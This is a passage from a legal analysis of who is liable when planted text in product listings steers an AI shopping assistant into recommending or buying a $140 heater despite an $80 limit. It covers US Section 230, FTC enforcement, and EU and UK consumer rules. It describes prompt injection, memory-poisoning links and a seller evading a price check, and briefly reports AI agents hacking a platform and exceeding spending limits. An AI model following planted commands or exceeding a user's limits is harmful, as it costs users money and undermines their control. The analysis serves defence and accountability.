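To defend a ranking, the provider could rely on *Suddeth*, because the provider applies the same method to every listing and a seller abused that method for its own purposes. The user might answer that a method that follows commands hidden in listings isn't neutral, because it favours sellers who cheat. This argument would be new, and *Dyroff* would make it hard to win in California.

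Immunity has to be assessed separately for each statement in a written recommendation. Suppose the assistant tells the user that the heater costs $140, warms a large room and is the safest choice. If the first two statements come from the listing and the assistant invented the third, the provider has a reasonable defence for the first two but a weak one for the third, which is the statement that matters in version C.

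An assistant that buys the heater for a user is not publishing content. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld a city rule that barred rental websites from processing bookings for unlicensed homes. The websites could comply by checking each booking request against the city's register, without reviewing any listing. The California court in *Bolger*, the exploding battery case, also rejected Amazon's Section 230 defence, because the claim was based on Amazon's role in the sale.

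These cases help a user who argues that the provider should have compared the total at checkout with the $80 limit. That check applies to the transaction, and the provider could add it without screening what sellers write. Section 230 is more likely to bar a claim that the provider should have filtered planted text out of listings, because that sounds like a duty to monitor other people's content. This is a problem for the user in version C, who would rely mainly on the missing filter.

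In *Doe v. Facebook*, a sex-trafficking victim argued that Instagram should have verified users' identities and ages, and that it should have offered a better way to report trafficking. Section 230 barred the first argument but not the second, because Meta could improve its reporting tool without necessarily monitoring posts. The heater's buyer could similarly argue that the assistant should have used a design that separates instructions from listings, as CaMeL does. That design changes what the assistant can do after reading a listing, without requiring anyone to decide which listings are acceptable.

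The same decision suggests that a claim over missing warnings would be difficult. The court held that Meta had no duty to warn Instagram users of the general possibility that criminals might harm them. A provider could argue that it likewise has no duty to warn users about dishonest sellers in general. The user would have a better claim if someone had told the provider about the particular seller before the purchase and the provider had done nothing.

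### Does the hidden text make it someone else's information?

If a seller manipulated the assistant, the provider can argue that the seller dictated the recommendation, so it is the seller's information even though the assistant worded it. The provider couldn't make this argument after an ordinary mistake.

How convincing this is depends partly on what the seller planted. If the hidden text falsely says that the heater won a safety test, and the assistant repeats the claim, the seller supplied the falsehood and the provider passed it on, much as a website passes on a false post. If the hidden text says only "choose this heater", it contains no claim to pass on, and any reasons the assistant gives the user are its own. *Bouck* is close to this situation, because the scammers supplied the idea and Meta's tool supplied some of the wording.

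Unlike the scammers, who used Meta's advertiser tool as intended, the heater's seller interfered with an assistant that the provider had built for shoppers. A court might hesitate to call a provider that was tricked a co-author of the result. But immunity under the statute depends on who was responsible for creating the information, and a company can be partly responsible for a sentence without meaning any harm.

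The user could also argue that the seller never "provided" the hidden command in the sense the statute requires. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the operator of an online newsletter published an email whose sender said he had never meant it for publication. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected the operator only if a reasonable person in his position would have thought the sender was providing the email for publication. A seller who hides a command in a page's metadata wants software to follow it and hopes people won't see it. The provider could reply that the seller clearly published the command by putting it on a public web page.

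Evidence that helps the user against the seller may hurt the user's claim against the provider. If reruns show that the assistant recommends the heater only when the planted text is present, they support the claim against the seller, but the provider would use them to argue that the recommendation came from the seller. A user who sues both could avoid some of this difficulty by focusing the claim against the provider on the order and the missing price check, where the source of the recommendation matters much less.

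### A defence, but no right to avoid the lawsuit

Until August 2026, companies could argue in the Ninth Circuit that Section 230 gave them a right not to be sued at all. Meta made that argument in thousands of lawsuits over addictive social media. A trial judge had let many of the claims continue, and Meta wanted to appeal immediately instead of waiting for the case to end.

On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, holding that Section 230 is a defence to liability rather than an immunity from suit. Immunity from suit is rarer. Courts mostly reserve it for government officials, and Congress has to grant it explicitly. If a trial judge wrongly rejects a Section 230 defence, an appeals court can correct the error after the final judgment. The Tenth Circuit reached the same conclusion in 2016.

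Trial judges can still dismiss a case early under Section 230, as Seeborg did in *Suddeth*. But a provider that loses such a motion now usually has to exchange evidence with the plaintiffs, and perhaps go to trial, before it can appeal. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cope (2026) argues that the cost will hurt services with less money than Meta and encourage them to take down users' posts. Masnick and Beadon present early dismissal as the statute's main benefit in *Section 230 stories*, on the technology blog Techdirt. But EPIC, a privacy group that supported the plaintiffs, warns that companies could make lawsuits longer and more expensive if allowed to appeal each ruling separately.

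If the heater buyer's lawsuit reaches the exchange of evidence, a court can make the provider hand over the assistant's logs. That could help the buyer a great deal, and a start-up might prefer to settle. This matters most in version C, where the loss is large enough to justify a lawsuit.

### Proposals in Congress

Several members of Congress want to repeal or narrow Section 230. In December 2025, a bipartisan group led by Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would repeal it two years after enactment. The delay is meant to push Congress and the technology companies to agree on a replacement. Without one, the heater's provider would lose the defence, even for showing a listing word for word. The user would still have to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for liability.

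The Algorithm Accountability Act, which Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced in November 2025, is narrower. It would require large social media platforms to take reasonable care that their recommendation algorithms don't cause foreseeable bodily injury or death, and would remove Section 230 protection from those that fail. A shopping assistant probably isn't a social media platform, and the bill wouldn't cover purely financial loss.

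A 2023 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal was a better fit for the heater case, because it would have removed Section 230 protection from claims that involve a service's use of generative AI. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. The two newer bills face the same January deadline as the AI LEAD Act.

### The European hosting exemption

The European Union's Digital Services Act protects hosting services, which store information supplied by users at their request, but it sets stricter conditions than US law does. A hosting service isn't liable for illegal content if it doesn't know about it and, where someone claims damages, isn't aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it finds out, it has to quickly remove the content or block access to it. So a complaint to a marketplace about a rigged heater listing can end the marketplace's protection in the EU, but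 not in most US courts. Britain kept a similar exemption after leaving the EU.

The host also has to stay fairly neutral. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the EU Court of Justice held that a marketplace can lose the exemption by promoting sellers' offers or helping to improve their presentation. The exemption doesn't protect an online marketplace from consumer law claims if the marketplace appears to be the supplier. The product liability directive uses much the same test.

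An assistant that recommends a heater from another company's website doesn't fit this exemption well. The seller didn't ask the provider to store anything, and the provider wrote the recommendation itself. A false entry in the assistant's memory is a closer fit, because the provider does store it. But the provider would have to explain who asked it to store the entry, given that the user never knew it was there.

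### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

On 28 May 2026, a German court ordered Google to stop repeating false claims from its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The summaries had wrongly linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. The court found that the system had confused the publishers with other companies (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

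A Munich court refused to treat Google as a host for its AI Overviews because the summaries use Google's own words and contained claims that appeared in no source, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The court also worried that treating the summaries like search results would leave people harmed by false AI statements without a legal remedy. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) explains that ordinary results differ because they list sources and quote from them directly. Google answered that people can look further and check for themselves, an argument the court had already rejected. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) finds the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

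The heater's buyer could use the first reason directly, since the assistant also writes in its own words. The second reason would help if the assistant had invented a claim, but not if it had repeated a lie the seller planted. The third is also weaker after manipulation, because the buyer can at least try to sue the seller, whereas only Google had made the false statements about the publishers.

The ruling is also only a preliminary order from a regional court, and in June Google was preparing to appeal. The order protects companies that an AI system described falsely. A shopper who relied on a false description would still need a ground for compensation under national law.

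## How does the FTC treat intermediaries that mislead?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't face several of the obstacles that would stop the heater's buyer. It needs no contract with the provider, the economic loss rule doesn't limit it, and it can pursue losses too small for any one person to sue over. Its main power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. AI products are not exempt, a point Sayyed (2026) treats as settled in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom.

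The FTC has brought several cases against intermediaries between sellers and buyers. None of the main ones involved a manipulated AI assistant, so a lawyer would have to argue the heater case by analogy to them.

### What counts as deceptive or unfair

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices. A company can also deceive consumers by leaving out something they need to know. The FTC doesn't have to show that any particular consumer was deceived, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes. It also doesn't have to prove intent, so a provider that sincerely believes a false claim about its own assistant can still break the law by making it.

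A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A practice can meet this test even if nobody lied. A small loss can count as substantial if enough people suffer it, so the $60 in version A could qualify once thousands of users have overpaid.

Whether the user could have avoided the loss depends on what went wrong and on who placed the order:

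| Loss | The assistant only recommended the heater | The assistant bought it |
|---|---|---|
| A: $60 overpaid | Probably avoidable, because the user saw the price | Probably not avoidable |
| B: worthless heater | Probably not, unless reviews or other warnings were easy to find | Not avoidable |
| C: fire | Not avoidable | Not avoidable |

So if the assistant only recommends products, the FTC would struggle to call the overpayment unfair. It would do better with a deception claim, based on what the provider told users about how the assistant chooses.

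### Paid results and "objective" rankings

The FTC's oldest guidance on this subject is about search engines. In 2001 the consumer group Commercial Alert complained that several search engines mixed paid and ordinary results. FTC staff took no formal action, but in 2002 they wrote to search companies recommending clear labels. By 2013 the labels had become harder to notice, so staff wrote again, to seven general search engines and 17 specialised ones for shopping, travel and local businesses. Staff reasoned that people expect a search engine to rank results by relevance, so a hidden payment misleads them. The 2013 letters also covered voice search. If someone asks a device to find an Italian restaurant, it should say aloud which results are paid.

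An AI assistant that recommends one heater gives the user even less chance to spot a paid result than a page of ten links does. But the letters are staff guidance that doesn't bind courts, and they concern payments to the search engine. In the heater case, the provider received no payment, so it had no advertisement to label. The letters would matter more if the provider earned a commission that affected the ranking.

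In 2020, the FTC brought a case against LendEDU, a company whose website compared student loans and other financial products. LendEDU described its information as objective and unbiased, and told visitors that payments from lenders didn't affect its rankings. The FTC alleged that lenders could in fact pay for a better position, and that most of the positive reviews of LendEDU on an outside site came from its employees, their friends and families, or other associates. LendEDU settled for $350,000, so no court tested the allegations.

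LendEDU knew that it was selling positions in its rankings, whereas the provider whose assistant recommended the heater may honestly believe that the assistant is impartial. That belief isn't a complete defence, because deception doesn't require intent. But the FTC would have to show that users understood "unbiased" as a promise about manipulation by outsiders as well as about the provider's own deals. Many users probably take it to mean only that nobody has paid the provider.

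The FTC can also act when no outside payment is involved. In 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of claiming without enough evidence that its product had no gender or racial bias. The FTC alleged that the company hadn't properly tested the software. By the same logic, a provider that advertises impartial recommendations should have tested whether sellers can sway them.

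### When someone else does the deceiving

The provider could respond that it was the seller who misled users. LeadClick, a marketing company, made much the same argument in *FTC v. LeadClick* (2016). LeanSpa, which sold weight-loss and colon-cleansing products, had hired LeadClick to find customers through a network of independent marketers. Some of those marketers built fake news sites where invented reporters praised the products. LeadClick hadn't created the fake sites, but it knew about them, sometimes asked for changes to their content, and bought advertising space on real news sites to send people to the fake ones.

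The Second Circuit held LeadClick liable for deception and upheld an order to pay $11.9 million. The court reasoned that a company is liable for someone else's deceptive content if it knows about the deception and either takes part directly or has the authority to control the content. Section 230 didn't protect LeadClick, partly because the company had helped develop the content.

In the heater example, the assistant's provider doesn't control the seller's listing and didn't know about the hidden text, so *LeadClick* gives the FTC little basis for a case against it. The case is stronger if a user reports the seller and the provider keeps recommending the heater, because the provider then knows about the problem and can easily stop the recommendation. It is even stronger against a company that runs both the marketplace and the assistant, since that company can also remove the listing.

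The knowledge requirement applies to other people's content. If a court treats the recommendation as the provider's own statement, the FTC doesn't need to prove that the provider knew it was false. The provider's liability therefore depends largely on who counts as the author of the assistant's answer, as it does under Section 230.

When the FTC alleges an unfair practice, it doesn't have to show that the intermediary wrote the misleading statement. Neovi ran Qchex, a website where people could create and send cheques, but it didn't properly check that users controlled the bank accounts they named. Fraudsters used it to draw cheques on strangers' accounts. Between 2000 and 2006, Neovi froze thousands of accounts for fraud, and users of those accounts had created cheques worth more than $400 million. Neovi argued that the fraudsters had caused the harm. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth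 Circuit held that Neovi had caused harm too, by running a system with an obvious weakness that it didn't fix. The court added that the FTC doesn't have to prove that a company actually knew of the harm, though Neovi had received many complaints.

An assistant that can pay for goods but doesn't check the total against the user's limit has a similar weakness. The scale of known abuse is very different, however. Neovi saw fraud on its own service for years, while nobody has published a count of purchases caused by planted text. Neovi's victims also had no dealings with it and couldn't protect themselves, whereas the heater's buyer chose to use an assistant and could perhaps have switched on an approval step.

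### Weak security and charges without consent

The closest precedent for a provider that was itself a victim is probably *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). Hackers broke into the hotel company's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole payment card details for more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had used easily guessed passwords, stored card details in readable text and failed to fix known weaknesses after the first attack.

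Wyndham argued that a business doesn't treat its customers unfairly when criminals attack the business. The Third Circuit disagreed, because a company can be responsible for foreseeable harm even when someone else causes it more directly. The court said the unfairness test weighs the likely harm to consumers against the cost of better security. This early ruling let the case continue. Wyndham then settled without paying anything and agreed to maintain a security programme for card data for 20 years.

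The heater's provider would struggle to distinguish *Wyndham*. Planted text is an outsider's attack on a system that handles customers' money, and providers have known about such attacks for some time. The provider's best reply would be that Wyndham neglected ordinary precautions, whereas nobody has found a complete defence against prompt injection. That argument works for a subtle false claim in a listing, but much less well if the assistant had no price check.

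An FTC order also has to specify what the company must do. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out an order that told a medical laboratory to adopt a reasonable data security programme, because it was too vague to enforce. An order to "resist manipulation" might fail for the same reason, but an order to block any purchase above the user's stated limit would probably be specific enough.

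The FTC's case against Amazon over in-app purchases is about consent rather than attacks. From November 2011, Amazon let apps, including many for children, charge for virtual goods without asking for a password. Parents with a card linked to their account found charges they had never approved. An Amazon manager internally called the situation "near house on fire". In March 2012, Amazon began requiring a password for single charges above $20, but smaller ones still went through without one.

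In 2016 a federal judge found that Amazon had acted unfairly by billing account holders without their informed consent. The judge rejected Amazon's defense that it gave refunds to people who complained, because many customers never noticed the charges and the time others spent seeking refunds was itself an injury. In 2017 Amazon and the FTC dropped their appeals, which made more than $70 million in charges eligible for refunds.

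The Amazon case helps the heater's buyer because the judge asked whether the account holder had agreed to the particular charge, and a user who set an $80 limit never agreed to pay $140. Card law doesn't help on this point, because giving the assistant a card, as the parents gave Amazon one, may be enough to make the charge authorized. Amazon, however, had designed the checkout and kept 30% of each charge, whereas the heater's provider earned nothing and an outsider triggered the order. A provider could also argue that a user who switches on automatic buying consents to purchases they haven't seen. That argument is reasonable for an order within the limit but poor for one above it.

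### Supplying a tool that others misuse

In all these cases the company ran a service through which consumers lost money. The FTC has found it harder to act against a company that only supplies a tool. In September 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of offering a feature that turned very little input into detailed customer reviews, with specifics the user had never supplied. Some subscribers had generated large numbers of reviews. That December the FTC finalised a consent order that banned Rytr from offering any service dedicated to writing reviews.

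Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, two of the five commissioners, dissented. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (2026), Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of a substantial injury that consumers can't avoid. He thought the FTC was stretching its authority by penalising a developer because other people could misuse a tool with many purposes. Ferguson was chairman by the end of 2025. The FTC set the order aside on 22 December that year after concluding that the original case didn't meet the requirements of Section 5, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026).

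The withdrawal matters more for the people who help manipulators than for the heater's provider. A company whose general writing tool produced the planted text could cite Rytr and argue that the tool has many honest uses. Microsoft traced ready-made links that write a company's name into an assistant's memory. The makers of those links have a weaker argument because they promote their tool for that purpose.

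A model developer that rents its model to a start-up could also cite Rytr, because it supplies a general tool and doesn't decide whether the shopping app has a price check. The provider is accused of more than equipping someone else to deceive people, because its own assistant gave its user bad advice or spent that user's money. Ferguson's objection about proof of injury still applies, though. The FTC would need evidence that real purchases went wrong, and laboratory tests of what a seller could do probably wouldn't satisfy him.

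### Ferguson on companies and their agents

Ferguson has been firmer about companies that deploy agents. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he rejected the idea that software becomes responsible because a company has given it the power to act, as PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports. He objected to describing agents as people, which he saw as a way for companies to avoid liability. He said nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" when a tool does what someone told it to do.

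In the heater case, both the user and the seller told the tool what to do. Ferguson's principle stops the provider from blaming the assistant, as AB 316 does in California, but not from blaming the seller. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that Ferguson also suggested developers should be liable when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests and the agents end up hacking someone. In those tests, unlike in the heater case, the instructions came from the developer.

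Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean that companies will need tamper-proof logs of who authorized a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Such a log would help the FTC show that an assistant had exceeded an $80 limit. But courts and later commissions don't have to follow these remarks, which Ferguson made as chairman at a conference.

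Five days later, an FTC official confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The investigation began before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). The official told reporters that the attack had made the matter more urgent. An FTC spokesperson later confirmed subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic but declined to say more, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026).

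The FTC sent subpoenas to major AI companies on 14 October. Each is more than 50 pages long and requires documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to a source quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC also plans to make executives testify. The investigation doesn't establish that anyone broke the law, and nothing public suggests that it covers shopping. But the FTC would also compare a company's marketing with its safeguards if it investigated an assistant that sellers can steer, and OpenAI now offers a payment wallet as well as ChatGPT.

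### The proposed statement on accuracy

The FTC has come closest to a theory of steering in its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which it published in July after a 2–0 vote. The FTC reasons that companies market their AI systems as trying to give the best answer they can, and that most users accept the answers without checking them. If a company secretly designs its system to pursue some other goal, the FTC considers that likely to be deceptive. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) reports that the company's motive makes no difference on this view.

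The FTC's main concern is politics. Its press release describes companies that distort answers for "undisclosed ideological objectives" and criticises a Colorado law on AI discrimination. One of its examples is a developer that trains a model to override facts to correct what the developer sees as historical injustices. But the reasoning also applies to financial motives. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the theory as covering ideological "or other objectives". That seems to include an assistant that claims to find the best product but was designed by its provider to prefer sellers who pay commission.

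Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC is targeting intentional steering through design. A manipulated assistant doesn't fit that description, because the provider never chose the seller's goal. Errors caused by the technology's limits don't by themselves raise a problem under Section 5, although misstating how often they happen may. A provider would say that vulnerability to planted text is one of those limits. It could still face a Section 5 claim for advertising that its assistant can't be tricked.

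In a joint comment led by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), about 20 attorneys general warn that developers may eventually be able to prevent false answers, and any that remain would then result from design decisions rather than technical limits. The same could happen with manipulation. Even if no defence is perfect, a provider that leaves out a cheap and proven one is making a choice.

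Under the proposal, a company can pursue another goal if it tells users prominently enough. A line in the terms of service is not enough, and the further the system departs from what people expect, the clearer and more persistent the notice has to be. For a shopping assistant, that probably means a notice about commission beside the recommendation. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the proposal also exempts cybersecurity measures. A filter that demotes suspicious listings should therefore be exempt, even though it will sometimes demote an honest seller.

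Much of the criticism is about the idea of a neutral answer. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that a model has no natural state for developers to depart from, because training shapes everything it produces, and that most questions have no single best answer to measure it against. When the firm asked three models for the most influential Americans of the 20th century, it got three different lists. This objection is quite strong for a choice between two decent $80 heaters but weak for a $140 heater, since the user supplied the standard. ZwillGen would rather have the FTC ask what a company claimed about its system and whether it had evidence, as the FTC did with IntelliVision.

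Other critics object to the FTC's role. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government can't make itself the arbiter of truth. Fentonmiller (2026) objects in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* that the proposal doesn't identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer and ignores Supreme Court decisions on free speech. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the FTC's premise that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. These objections have less force against a claim about shopping, because regulators have long been able to punish misleading commercial claims, and the heater's price and the user's limit are plain facts.

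The statement would have limited legal weight even in final form. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes policy statements as normally the least binding guidance an agency issues. They can't create new duties, and a court would still apply the ordinary deception test.

### Three providers

Suppose the same planted text fools three assistants, and each buys the $140 heater.

The first provider advertised "unbiased picks". The FTC would argue that this was a factual claim, that it mattered to people choosing an assistant, and that it was false while sellers could dictate the results. It wouldn't have to prove that the provider knew the claim was false. Much would depend on testing, because a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If the provider had never tested its assistant against planted text, or had found that such text often worked, the FTC would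 have a good case. If the assistant resisted nearly every attack in realistic tests, one failure probably wouldn't make the claim deceptive. A provider that claims to block 98% of attacks should be able to prove that figure. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising an AI-text detector as 98% accurate when it had scored 53% in a test on ordinary writing.

The second provider made no such claim, but it had received reports of planted text and did nothing about them. The FTC would rely on unfairness, citing *Neovi* and *Wyndham*. The users couldn't reasonably have avoided the loss because they couldn't see the planted text and the assistant placed the orders. A price check would have cost almost nothing, so the provider would have little to weigh against the users' loss.

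The expensive filter from the earlier example was clearly worth its cost only if the overpayments counted along with the fires. Section 5's unfairness test includes financial losses, so the filter is worth having under that test.

The second provider's best defence may be that the harm is still small. About 177,000 manipulated purchases at $60 each would match the $10.6 million in *Wyndham*. The law sets no minimum, but the FTC has to choose its cases, and it would probably want evidence of many complaints, or of injuries, before taking this one.

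The third provider had a price check and a filter, tested each new model and acted on reports. Suppose the seller got past the price check by listing the heater at $79 and adding a false $61 "delivery upgrade" after the check had run. The check would be flawed, but the FTC has accepted in data security cases that a breach doesn't by itself prove that a company broke the law. The FTC would have to show that some further precaution was worth its cost, and the provider's best evidence would be its testing records. The provider would probably not be liable for unfairness unless it learned of the trick and didn't fix the flaw.

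Those precautions wouldn't protect the third provider from a deception claim if it had promised that the assistant "never" exceeds a user's budget, because honest effort isn't a defence to a false claim. So a careful company with bold advertising could face a stronger deception case than a careless one that promised nothing. That gives providers a reason to promise less in their marketing, which is useful to users but doesn't make the assistants safer.

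### Who would get the money?

Even a clear violation may not get the buyer a refund. The buyer can report the provider to the FTC but can't sue under Section 5, because only the FTC can enforce it. The FTC can seek an order that changes how the assistant works, which would protect future users but not compensate someone who has already overpaid.

Until 2021 the FTC regularly asked federal courts to order refunds under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it seek injunctions. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about misleading payday loans, a lower court had used section 13(b) to order $1.27 billion in restitution and disgorgement. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the section doesn't authorize such payments. The awards in *LeadClick*, *Neovi* and the Amazon case all came before that decision. The legal tests in those cases still stand, but the FTC can no longer use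 section 13(b) to get money from a court.

The FTC has two main ways to seek refunds for consumers. If a company breaks a specific FTC rule, the agency can ask a court for refunds directly. The FTC could do this to a seller who planted fake reviews, since a rule bans them, but no rule covers manipulated assistants. Otherwise, the FTC must first win an administrative case, which can take years, and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

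That second requirement fits the seller, who may have vanished, much better than the provider, who was also fooled. Only the first provider looks vulnerable, and only if it advertised "unbiased picks" after its own tests had shown otherwise. The second was careless, but carelessness isn't usually dishonesty. The third would easily defeat a claim that it met the requirement. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 unless the company broke a rule or had formal notice that the conduct was unlawful. A company can still agree to pay in a settlement, as LendEDU did.

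*AMG* limits only the FTC, and state attorneys general can often do more. Depending on the state's consumer protection statute, an attorney general can ask a court for both refunds and penalties in the first case against a company. Colorado allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The attorneys general suing OpenAI are relying on such statutes.

Some state laws also direct courts to consider how the FTC and federal courts interpret Section 5, so *Wyndham* or the Amazon case could support a state's lawsuit, or the buyer's own claim if the state statute allows one. The FTC has created some uncertainty by arguing in its proposed statement that Section 5 overrides state laws that would force companies to mislead users. The attorneys general reply that only Congress or the courts can decide that. Even if the FTC is right, its argument shouldn't apply to a state law requiring an assistant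 to respect an $80 limit, because that law wouldn't force the provider to mislead anyone.

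## What do British and European consumer rules require?

Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide for itself that a company broke consumer law, fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and order it to compensate consumers, without first going to court. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) explains that these powers cover the conduct of a company's AI agents in the same way as human conduct. The US Federal Trade Commission has weaker powers and can rarely win money for consumers in its first case against a company.

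Britain and the EU both rely on general rules against unfair selling, and neither has a consumer statute written for AI assistants. Their rules are similar because Britain adopted the EU's before leaving the EU.

### What the British Act forbids

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans unfair commercial practices. A business can break it by misleading people, leaving out information they need, pressuring them, or failing to show professional diligence. Professional diligence is roughly the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from an honest business in that field. For most of these breaches, the practice must also be likely to make an average consumer take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.

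*AI shopping agents*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the definition of a commercial practice is wide enough to cover how a provider designs and runs its assistant. So in the heater example, the assistant's provider could break the Act even though another business sells the heater. CMS gives the examples of an assistant that misreads a retailer's information, misunderstands the user's instructions, or doesn't reveal that a seller paid for the recommendation. An assistant that offers to buy a specific product may also have to show the product's main features, the total price, the seller's identity and any right to cancel. If it doesn't, the provider may be in breach even if nobody loses money.

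An assistant is probably misleading a British user if it recommends the £140 heater as the best match for a request for one under £80. If the assistant buys the heater without asking, the user makes no decision about it, so a regulator would have to point to an earlier decision, such as switching on automatic buying. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the EU Court of Justice held that even the decision to enter a shop can count as a relevant decision. British courts may still find that ruling persuasive.

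The Act is more specific about reviews. Anyone who publishes information derived from consumer reviews must take reasonable steps to exclude fake ones. An assistant that tells the user "buyers rate this heater highly" seems to be publishing such information. If the seller invented the reviews, the assistant's provider would have to show what it did to catch them. A planted command to choose the heater isn't a review, so the CMA would have to rely on the general rules.

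### The March guidance

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) says that businesses are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. They should test an agent before use, have people check its work regularly, and fix problems quickly, especially when the agent deals with large numbers of customers. A business may break the law if it hasn't trained its agent properly or checked that its supplier did.

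The US law firm Cooley (2026) reads this as holding the business that deploys the agent responsible, not the company that trained the model. On that reading, a start-up that uses another company's model in its shopping app can't defend itself to the CMA by blaming the model's developer, although it might have a contract claim against that developer.

In one CMA example close to the heater case, a deal comparison service uses an agent to ask customers what they want and recommend the cheapest matches. The results should fit the customer's criteria, and the service should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. If the agent keeps including deals that don't match, the business should correct it quickly. The £140 heater fails the test of fitting the customer's criteria, whatever caused the mistake. But the word "keeps" suggests that the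 CMA is mainly concerned with businesses that let known problems continue.

The CMA reportedly revised the guidance in October. It seems to have kept the main premise, because a month later it still cited the guidance for the principle that agents are subject to the same rules as any other product.

### Agents that work for the shopper

Most of the March guidance concerns businesses that use an agent to deal with their own customers, for example to answer questions or process refunds. The comparison with an employee works well in these cases. If a retailer's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a heater is suitable for a bathroom, the retailer is responsible, just as it would be if a shop assistant had said so.

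The rules work less neatly for an assistant that shops on the user's behalf. The provider is a business supplying the user with a service, and the guidance makes it responsible for what the assistant does. But in dealings with the retailer, the assistant's order probably counts as the user's own. The user may therefore have to pay the retailer £140 and then try to recover £60 from the provider.

The retailer's duties also assume a human shopper. Under the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013, an online retailer must clearly show the price and main features just before the order, and the buyer must explicitly accept an obligation to pay. CMS asks how this could apply to someone who tells an assistant to buy a blue T-shirt for £30 to £40 from any store, without approving the final choice. It suggests that giving the information to the assistant might be enough if the assistant acts as the consumer's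 personal agent. If so, the heater's seller could meet its duty to inform the buyer by showing the £140 price to the assistant it had tricked.

The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper published alongside the guidance, deals more directly with this kind of assistant. It warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and concludes that steering consumers in ways that harm their economic interests is likely to be unlawful. It mostly discusses agents designed to serve commercial goals, rather than agents hijacked by outsiders. Its case study of a personal shopping agent suggests safeguards including confirmation before high-risk actions, strong logs, and "liability if agent acts outside customer instructions". That last safeguard would give the heater's buyer a claim for the £60, but the CMA offered it as an illustration, not a statement of existing law.

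### Four regulators and Meta's Muse

By autumn 2026 the question was practical, because Meta was about to launch Muse, its personal AI agent, in Britain. On 30 October the four regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the four will work together. The regulators are the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator and Ofcom, the communications regulator.

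On 16 November the DRCF (2026) wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers about what the regulators expect from companies launching these products. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the regulators' complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Loosemore wants the government to take a position too, because people will also use agents to deal with public services, where mistakes may be harder to fix than a bad purchase.

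Muse launched on 24 November. Fourteen British retail and travel companies joined the launch, including Argos and Currys, and users can complete purchases as well as compare offers (Business Quarter, *Meta brings agentic commerce to Britain*, 2026). The CMA (2026) published a statement about Muse the same day. It argues that suppliers of such agents know far more about the risks than their customers do, so they have to understand those risks and act on them. Suppliers must explain what each level of autonomy means, let users control it easily, and make sure that the agent works as advertised. Their terms should not contain "surprises for the consumer about where responsibility lies if something goes wrong".

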